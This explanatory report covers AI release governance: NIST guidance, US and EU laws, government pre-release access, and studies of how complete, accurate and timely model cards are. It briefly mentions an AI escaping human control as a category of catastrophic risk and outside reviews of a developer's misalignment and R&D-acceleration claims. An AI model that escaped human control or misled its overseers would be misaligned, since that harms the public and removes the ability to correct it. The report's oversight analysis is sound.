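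It is less clear whether using the framework makes products safer. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) leaves evaluation of the framework to future work and encourages users to check whether it has improved their management of risk. It cites no study that compares harm before and after adoption, or between companies that do and don't use the framework. Such a study would have to account for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to adopt it. The benefits NIST expects are mostly better processes, such as explicit go/no-go decisions and clearer accountability. These could plausibly prevent injuries, but a company could have all of them and still set its risk limits too high.

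### The revision and the draft documentation standard

NIST plans to update the Playbook after it revises version 1.0 of the framework. Version 1.0 still uses the term "artificial intelligence", although federal agencies have had to write "super intelligence" since September 2026.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change in the revision. In the central chapter, this most clearly affects Govern 3, which concerns workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The provisions on go/no-go decisions, outside assessment and residual risk don't mention any of these subjects, so NIST could carry out the instruction without changing them. The effect on Measure 2.11, which covers fairness and bias, is harder to predict. If NIST weakened it, the company in the example would have less encouragement to test whether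 Spanish-speaking patients get worse replies, though it could still do so.

On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The profile will point operators to specific practices to consider when they use AI. It is still at an early stage, so operators can't yet use it as a set of release conditions.

In March 2025, NIST started its Zero Drafts project, in which its staff write a thorough first draft of a standard and then hand it to the private organisations that develop standards. In its *Extended Outline* (September 2025), NIST asked reviewers which parts of its model documentation templates should be compulsory. The full draft followed in July 2026.

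*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out eight fields for describing a model. It requires only the information that identifies the model. It recommends a section on governance and makes intended use, training and evaluation optional. A developer could therefore publish a card that conforms to the basic template without reporting any test results.

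The draft also has a more detailed default profile, which recommends including intended use and evaluation, but a card that omits them still conforms. Even in this profile, results for separate groups, descriptions of unsuitable uses and the company's review processes are optional. Mitchell and colleagues made the first two central to their 2018 proposal.

Amironesei and Dunietz want templates that suit every kind of model and organisation. One argument for asking so little is that a simple format used by thousands of developers may do more good than a strict one that most ignore. Anyone can also write a stricter profile for a particular field. A group of hospitals could require the sections on evaluation and unsuitable uses, and refuse to buy from a supplier whose card omits them. The template would then be part of a release gate, because the supplier would have to complete the tests before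 selling to those hospitals.

Amironesei and Dunietz also recommend starting the card early in development and dividing the work among the people who know each part of the model, with one or more coordinators. They observe that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions. This supports the case for writing the card before release, although the draft lets companies decide when to publish it.

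The draft covers only datasets and models, which is a more serious limitation for products. It excludes complete systems and even the filters that developers often supply with a model. In the patient-reply example, the filter made the assistant safe enough to try by reducing the failure rate from 3% to about 0.2%, but a card that followed the draft would leave the filter out. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, had urged NIST to give clearer guidance on documenting whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Amironesei and Dunietz leave this to future work because they consider the practice less mature. Anthropic's system cards and Microsoft's application cards are some examples NIST could study.

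The comment period ended on 16 September 2026. NIST plans to publish a final version and submit it to the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If that committee and its international counterpart take up the proposal, other countries and companies can still change it. Any resulting standard will be voluntary, like the framework.

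## Which laws and government contracts require these controls?

Lawmakers have mostly required AI companies to document their models. Fewer rules require a risk assessment, and none of the US laws below requires a private company to let its reviewers block a launch. The table shows the requirements as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who is covered | What must exist before release | Penalty | Status |
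|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU | Technical documentation; for the most powerful models, also a risk assessment and safeguards | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A transparency report, at the latest on release day | Up to $1 million per violation, for large companies | In force |
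| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | A public summary of the training data | None of its own | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Much the same as SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Texas AI law | Almost anyone who develops or deploys AI in Texas | Nothing | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, and up to $40,000 a day if it continues | In force |
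| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | An impact assessment and a risk management programme | Never applied | Repealed; replacement starts 1 January 2027 |
| US budget office memoranda | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Model documentation; for high-impact uses, tests and an impact assessment | Loss of the contract, or an end to the agency's use | In effect |
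| OCC supervisory framework | Bank examiners | Nothing | None | Issued November 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Nothing | None | Detailed terms unpublished |

### Documents due at release

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires such a company to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A system card or model card containing this information counts as the report.

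None of those items is a test result. Only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A smaller company could release a very capable model with a card that offers no evidence of safety and still comply. The penalty clause also covers only large developers. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

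The report may come out on release day, so outsiders can't use it to object beforehand. It can still delay a launch, because a company breaks the law if it releases the model before finishing the report.

AB 2013, a separate California law, covers one part of the original model card, the training data. Before releasing a generative AI system to Californians, developers of any size must post a summary of where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether they bought or licensed it. The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general rules against unfair business practices.

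New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed a replacement that closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

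The final version of New York's RAISE Act drops the earlier drafts' requirement for outside audits but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California usually allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the state's requirements could grow without another vote in the legislature.

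Most of the documentation required by the EU AI Act goes to regulators and business customers. A company that offers a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the European Commission's AI Office, and must tell developers who build on the model what it can and can't do. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance published in July 2025, provides a Model Documentation Form for this information, which includes the model's design, training, data and energy use. The company must also publish a summary of its training content, but the public may never see the completed form.

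### Risk assessments

The EU sets extra duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, including by red teaming, and assess and reduce the risks. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice agree to write a Safety and Security Model Report before a model goes on the market. They normally give it to the AI Office by the time of release, though the office can allow up to 15 more working days if it receives an interim report. They also agree to go ahead only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. This comes closer to a release gate than any of the other rules, although each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI, Anthropic,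 Google and Microsoft signed the Code, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties in some other way.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews test results and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. If OpenAI, for instance, ignored a step in its framework, California's attorney general could seek a fine even if nobody had been hurt.

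This gives a company a reason to keep its promises but also to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to break than a rule to pause at a stated threshold. California partly addresses this by requiring companies to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

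SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack largely unsupervised, or escaping human control. A health chatbot that gave dangerous advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would fall outside this definition. SB 53 therefore supports capability-based reviews like OpenAI's much more than Microsoft's sensitive-use reviews.

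### Colorado's repealed law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have come much closer to requiring sensitive-use reviews. It covered AI used in consequential decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Deployers would have had to assess the impact of each high-risk use, run a risk management programme and notify the attorney general if they found discrimination. They could have shown "reasonable care" by making that programme consistent with the NIST framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

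The Act contained a separate defence for a company that discovered a violation through user feedback, red teaming or internal review. To use it, the company would have had to both cure the violation and otherwise comply with the NIST framework or a comparable standard.

No company used either provision. The legislature moved the start date from February to June 2026, and the law was then challenged in federal court, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original was due to take effect. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

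According to Holland & Knight (2026), the replacement voids contract clauses between developers and deployers that would make one party pay for the other's discriminatory use of automated decisions. An employer that discriminates with a hiring tool can't use such a clause to pass the cost to the supplier, so both have a reason to check the tool even though the law no longer requires an impact assessment.

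### The defence in Texas

Texas prohibits a short list of AI practices, mostly only when they are intentional. For example, a company may not build AI intended to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Evidence that a system works worse for one group is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate. The official text, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), allows a company to escape liability if it discovers its own violation through certain methods, such as feedback, red teaming or an internal review process. Only a company that relies on internal review must also substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

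Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for rented flats. An engineer deliberately adds a rule that marks down people of one religion, and an internal reviewer finds it after release. To use the NIST route, the company would have to show that its review process found the rule and that it substantially complied with a suitable framework. If the software isn't generative AI, the general NIST framework or ISO 42001 would probably be a better choice than the profile. If a red team had found the rule instead, the company wouldn't need to show compliance with NIST.

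The hardest part would be proving "substantial" compliance. NIST's suggestions are optional and the Texas statute sets no minimum number, so a court would have to decide how many are enough. A sensible company would keep a list of the suggestions it adopted, evidence that staff carried them out, reasons for leaving out the rest, and a dated report of the discovery. The statute doesn't require the discovery to come before the attorney general's notice, but a court would surely find an earlier discovery more convincing.

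The Texas defence refers to the latest version of the NIST profile, which adds some uncertainty. If NIST removes a provision, the defence changes too, without any vote in Texas.

Many companies may never need the NIST defence. The attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing, and can't sue if the company fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. The attorney general also can't seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. A company that finds and removes the religious rule before launch therefore avoids the penalty, which is a stronger reason for pre-release review than the NIST defence.

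After a complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of the system's purpose, training data, performance metrics, known limitations and safeguards. Most of this belongs in a model card, so a company with a good card would already have much of its answer.

### Government buyers and bank examiners

The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025 requires federal agencies that buy language models to obtain the supplier's acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report bad outputs. A supplier without a card must therefore write one to sell a language model to these agencies.

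The memorandum carries out a presidential order against "woke AI", so agencies collect this documentation mainly to judge whether a model is truthful and politically neutral. A model card written for that purpose could omit the results a hospital or benefits office needs.

An earlier memorandum, M-25-21 of April 2025, requires something closer to a sensitive-use review. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. The agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet the requirements, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. These rules apply only to the government's own use of AI, so a private hospital could use the same product without any of these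 checks.

Bank regulators have chosen a lighter approach. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. Under the framework, uses with more serious consequences may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, more human oversight and more independent validation. The OCC notes that a simple agent with permission to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Microsoft similarly selects products for review by their possible effects.

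The OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards. Under it, a bank "may" assess each use before deployment and give someone approval authority at important stages, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But a bank would be unwise to ignore it, because examiners at the OCC and the Federal Reserve had already begun asking about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations, according to Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026). A bank that can't explain who approved its loan chatbot may have difficulty in an examination even if it has broken no AI rule.

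Treating guidance as a rule has a precedent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the regulators' earlier guidance on model risk was legally a rule despite its label, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

### Early access for the federal government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs officials to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for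 up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose.

This review differs from a company's own in its scope and in who makes the decisions. Microsoft's reviewers asked whether Copilot Health might mislead a patient, while the order covers only the cyber capabilities of very powerful models. A company's reviewers know their own tests and can tell the product team exactly what to fix. Under the order, officials share classified assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may learn that officials are worried about its model without learning exactly why. The order gives officials no power to refuse a release, and it rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

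Two government actions soon cast doubt on whether the arrangement was voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use until July. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI wrote that it did not want such limited access to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In July the administration cleared a wider launch.

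The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The centre is a liberal think tank that often criticises the president, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June. The argument is persuasive for the most capable models, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its market overnight can't treat a government request as optional. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it mainly objects to secret rules without a clear right of appeal. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions that courts can review.

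The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner, who also wrote the centre's article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered. A company can't easily build such a framework into its release process without knowing when the rules apply.

### Serious review or paperwork

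Supporters of legal duties argue that companies can't be relied on to restrain themselves while they compete. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. California's legislature gave a more practical reason for SB 53, finding that the main developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, makes a similar case for mandatory checks in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, objecting that Colorado removed important safety and testing requirements.

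Some evidence suggests that laws change what companies review. OpenAI addressed the risk of manipulation again in the framework it wrote for new laws, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must assess that risk. Microsoft searched its products for uses that the EU had banned. Both companies looked for something they might otherwise have missed, but neither has shown that a product became safer as a result.

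Critics reply that broad duties take time away from useful work. This was part of Hochul's complaint about the first RAISE Act, because a company that can't tell what a law requires may document everything without examining any of it closely. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* argues that even the reduced Texas law burdens a very wide range of businesses. In banking, American Banker reports that rules designed for older statistical models created uncertainty when applied to language models and slowed careful deployments. But it warns that regulators leave a gap if they remove an unsuitable framework without replacing it.

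Meta's automated privacy reviews are the best evidence that legally required reviews can become paperwork. The company's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission prevented it from dropping the reviews altogether, but did not guarantee that a person would think hard about each product.

Legal duties probably do more good than harm, but a company can easily satisfy a duty to produce a document by writing a poor one. A company has more reason to take a review seriously if someone outside the product team reads the result and can act on it, as the EU's AI Office can. The Texas approach also helps because it rewards a company for finding its own violations. Without such legal protection, lawyers may advise staff not to write down dangers that a court could later read about.

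Congress may soon change the balance between state and federal AI rules. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would also override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That bill would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Under the Senate bill, developers would face fewer state disclosure rules, and a US statute would for the first time explicitly let someone outside the company stop a release.

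## Are published model cards complete, accurate and on time?

A company can satisfy most AI documentation laws by publishing a document, but how useful the document is depends on whether it covers what readers need, is accurate and appears in time. A model card may have every section filled in but give the wrong error rate, or it may be accurate but reach a hospital a month after the hospital started using the model. Researchers have studied completeness the most because anyone can count empty sections. Accuracy is much harder to check because the developer usually holds the evidence.

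### Model cards in 2022

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?*, uses data from just before ChatGPT's release, so its results are dated. Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 74,970 models posted on Hugging Face by 1 October 2022 and found that 32,111 (43%) had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers used software to search each card for words that indicate a particular section.

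| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually explained how they had trained a model but rarely reported how well it worked. Even among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, more than half had no evaluation section. When developers did report results, they tended to give one figure for the whole test set, a practice that Mitchell and colleagues designed model cards to end.

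Most sections also became rarer over time. Environmental impact was an exception, but model-building software had written about 85% of those sections automatically. Software can record how much electricity a training run used, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it fails on photographs taken in poor light.

A keyword search also can't show whether a section is any good. For *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) read 132 documents by hand. The documents were 102 model cards from Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub and various companies, and 30 model descriptions that didn't claim to be cards. The researchers checked each one against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the original proposal for model cards. For 18 of the questions, fewer than half the documents contained the information. Only 32% listed unsuitable uses and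 35% discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% described what the developers had done about an ethical problem or gave measurements to support their account.

Hugging Face calls its model descriptions "model cards" and offers training in writing them, but on average they contained about as much information as the GitHub descriptions that never mentioned model cards. Companies' own cards did better and ranked first on 11 of the 22 questions.

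Cards marked "yes" on the same question could also differ greatly in quality. For example, two cards both counted as describing the material the model was meant for. In one, the developer described the model only as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model", leaving users to guess whether it would handle text messages as well as newspaper articles. In the other, Nvidia warned that its model for detecting people in images might miss anything that was smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, more than 20% hidden, or in dim light.

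Bhat and colleagues then tried to improve model cards with DocML, a tool that shows a card's sections beside the code while a data scientist works. It explains each section, links to good examples and warns the user about empty sections. They gave 16 data scientists an unfinished card that contradicted the code in three places, without telling them about the errors. Half of them used DocML.

Three of the eight DocML users added information about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, while nobody in the other group did. But the DocML users corrected nine of the 24 errors in their cards, and the others corrected ten. The tool seems to have made people think about more subjects without making them better at spotting mistakes. With so few participants and about 20 minutes for each task, either result could be partly due to chance.

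### Completeness since then

Almost all popular open-weight models, which anyone can download, now have model cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card. About 75% had fields specifically about safety, 85% stated a licence and 21% referred to an acceptable use policy.

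The researchers searched the cards for keywords based on the risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile. They found terms about information security in the documentation for 288 models, about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for 256, and about harmful bias for 183. These counts probably overstate how many models were tested for each risk, because a developer can mention a risk without testing for it. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections relied on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content". A clinic can't learn from such a disclaimer which harmful content the model may generate, how often, or in response to what prompts.

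Developers also rarely said which other models had influenced theirs. A company can train a new model partly on an older model's answers, and the new model may inherit the older one's behavior, including which topics it refuses to discuss. If the card omits the older model, a customer who knows about a fault in that model has no reason to look for it in the new one.

Differences in downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much model cards covered, and the identity of the developer mattered much more. In 2022 the most downloaded models had fuller cards than average, but that average included thousands of obscure models. Among models that are already popular, a thin card doesn't seem to reduce downloads.

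The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies rather than individual model cards. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering a specific fact about the company's main model or how people use it. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers collected the information for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

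Companies scored an average of 41 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM scored 95, the Index's highest score so far, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were in the middle, averaging 36. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers do. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, and what happened once people started using their models.

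The average had been 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, which may explain part of the fall. But the rewrite does not easily explain Meta's drop from 60 to 31, since Amazon lost only two points. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not, even though it was among the top scorers.

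A high score on the Index is evidence of openness rather than safety. IBM could disclose 95 facts about a model that was unsuitable for use in a hospital, although the disclosures would make the hospital more likely to discover the problem.

### Late and missing cards

In 2025 three leading developers each released an important model without a card.

| Model | Release | Card | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
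| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April, about three weeks later | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None, though OpenAI published some test results in May | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025, six weeks later | No detailed explanation at the time |

A Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that the company had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available. But Google had opened the model to free users of its Gemini app within days. Bad medical advice does the same harm whether or not the model is labeled "experimental". A company that wants to publish its card before release therefore has to define release as the moment outsiders can use the model. Otherwise, it can postpone the card by changing the label.

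OpenAI's better argument was that GPT-4.1 was no more capable than its existing model o3 and introduced no new way of interacting with AI. If o3 couldn't help someone build a weapon, a weaker model probably couldn't either. That reasoning works for a capability-based review, but it doesn't cover everyday harms. A less capable model can invent more facts or treat some groups worse, and the businesses building products on GPT-4.1 needed to know whether it did.

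Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. The tests may well have informed xAI's decision to release the model, but for six weeks nobody outside the company could verify his claim or judge whether the tests were good enough.

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have published their model cards on time in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September. On 10 September, *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) listed both models among the previous week's releases. The card for the 5.2 versions is dated 9 November, the day Anthropic released them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in mid-November, and by 21 November Mowshowitz (2026) had reviewed its card at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

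OpenAI also now seems to publish cards for a wider range of models. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a full card for an October update to two existing models, and includes tests of health advice, hallucinations, deception and answers to users under 18. An update like this might not have had a card under the reasoning OpenAI applied to GPT-4.1.

It is harder to say whether the rest of the industry has caught up. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online summary of developers' disclosures, covers 28 models from nine developers, including Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. It gives each model's release month but not its card's date, so it doesn't show whether xAI, for example, has become more punctual since Grok 4. California now requires the largest developers to publish by release day, which should at least make long delays riskier.

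### Repeating a company's tests

Outsiders can easily find some mistakes in a model card. Winecoff and Bogen cite research that found incorrect licence information in public documentation, which could lead developers to break a model's licence unknowingly. They also report that hurried staff sometimes copy text from another system's documentation. The resulting card looks complete and would pass a keyword search.

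Test results are harder to check. Wan and colleagues found that companies published many results but often too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has seen the questions before can get a high score by remembering the answers, so a card can report the score correctly and still overstate how well the model handles new questions.

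Campsie and colleagues describe a similar problem with comparisons. Developers may report the same benchmark but use different versions, tools or settings. If one company lets its model search the web during a test and another doesn't, a score of 80% for each isn't equivalent. A customer who compared the scores would be misled, even if neither card contained a false statement.

### METR and Anthropic's risk report

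One of the most detailed outside checks of a developer's statements concerns Anthropic's Risk Report, which supports its system cards. The 186-page report, published in August 2026, covers February to July, and part of it is about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. Progress that fast would leave the company and everyone else less time to notice a dangerous ability and prepare for it.

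In the public version of its report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The outside evaluator METR read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

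The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was some way below the threshold, when the company thought it might already have crossed it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

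METR had access to far more information than an ordinary reader. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed employees about 15 times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

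METR also made its own estimate of Anthropic's recent progress. On a scale that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other defensible analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. Overall, METR judged that progress had sped up by a factor of about two, but it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

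This estimate alone doesn't prove that the August report was wrong, because it includes later months and its range extends well below two. The difference between Anthropic's public and private wording is stronger evidence, because both describe the same period.

Readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and arguably responsible if fast progress is the danger, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. METR could still give its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore have to trust METR as well as Anthropic, which is better than having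 only the company's word.

What an outside check can find seems to depend on how much access the reviewer has. In the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model's effect on its research was in line with current trends and that METR's testing was consistent with this assessment. That may have been accurate, but it isn't very reassuring if the trend is getting steeper, and METR could examine whether it was only after spending weeks with the company's internal data.

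*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in the Mythos 5.2 card of 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the research threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that the company had met it, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both can be true, since the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's direction. But anyone who read only the card would have missed the filing's conclusion, which was the more important of the two.

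### Terms of an outside review

METR had also examined Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. In May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the two had discussed. Outside reviewers can therefore get a company to correct its account, although in this case readers had been relying on the first version for months.

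The November review also came late, twelve weeks after the report it assessed, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 in the meantime. Careful checks take time, so a company that releases models every two months will often be selling the next one before reviewers finish checking the evidence for the last.

Reviews also differ in how free the reviewers are. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a reader who doesn't know the terms of a review can't tell whether it was published only because it was favourable.

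*Audit Cards* (2025) analyzes 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, draws on interviews with ten experts and proposes a standard way to report these details. Reviewers would record who they are, what they examined, which methods they used, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed their work. METR already discloses much of this. If system cards included the same information for every outside test, readers could tell whether the reviewers had spent eleven weeks inside the company or a few days with a finished model.

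A company can also be wrong about its own product without hiding anything. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on cybersecurity, describes how Anthropic revised an earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons because it had discovered a gap in its safeguards that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anyone relying on the earlier rating would have trusted a filter that covered less than Anthropic thought. An outside reviewer who only compared the public statement with the company's internal documents would probably have found that they matched.

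### Who reads model cards

The 2022 study of Hugging Face also tested whether better cards affect how often models are downloaded. One of the researchers, who worked for Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was around 600 words long. The researchers compared downloads of these models in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with downloads of 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

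The researchers added the cards in two batches. In the batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29% (confidence interval 11% to 47%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for models without new cards, so the cards had no visible effect. The researchers suspect that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the larger batch. That may be right, but a result that appears only in the smaller batch is weak evidence.

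More downloads also don't mean better decisions. If a card warns that a model works badly on medical images, a hospital that reads the card should not download the model. A trial that counts only downloads would record this as a failure.

Studies of people at work suggest that many don't read documentation closely. According to Winecoff and Bogen, AI practitioners often skim it and then arrange a meeting to ask questions. Designers often prefer to talk directly to the data scientists. This works well enough inside one company, where the person who built the model may be nearby. A clinic that buys a model from a large developer usually can't ask that person, so it depends much more on the model card.

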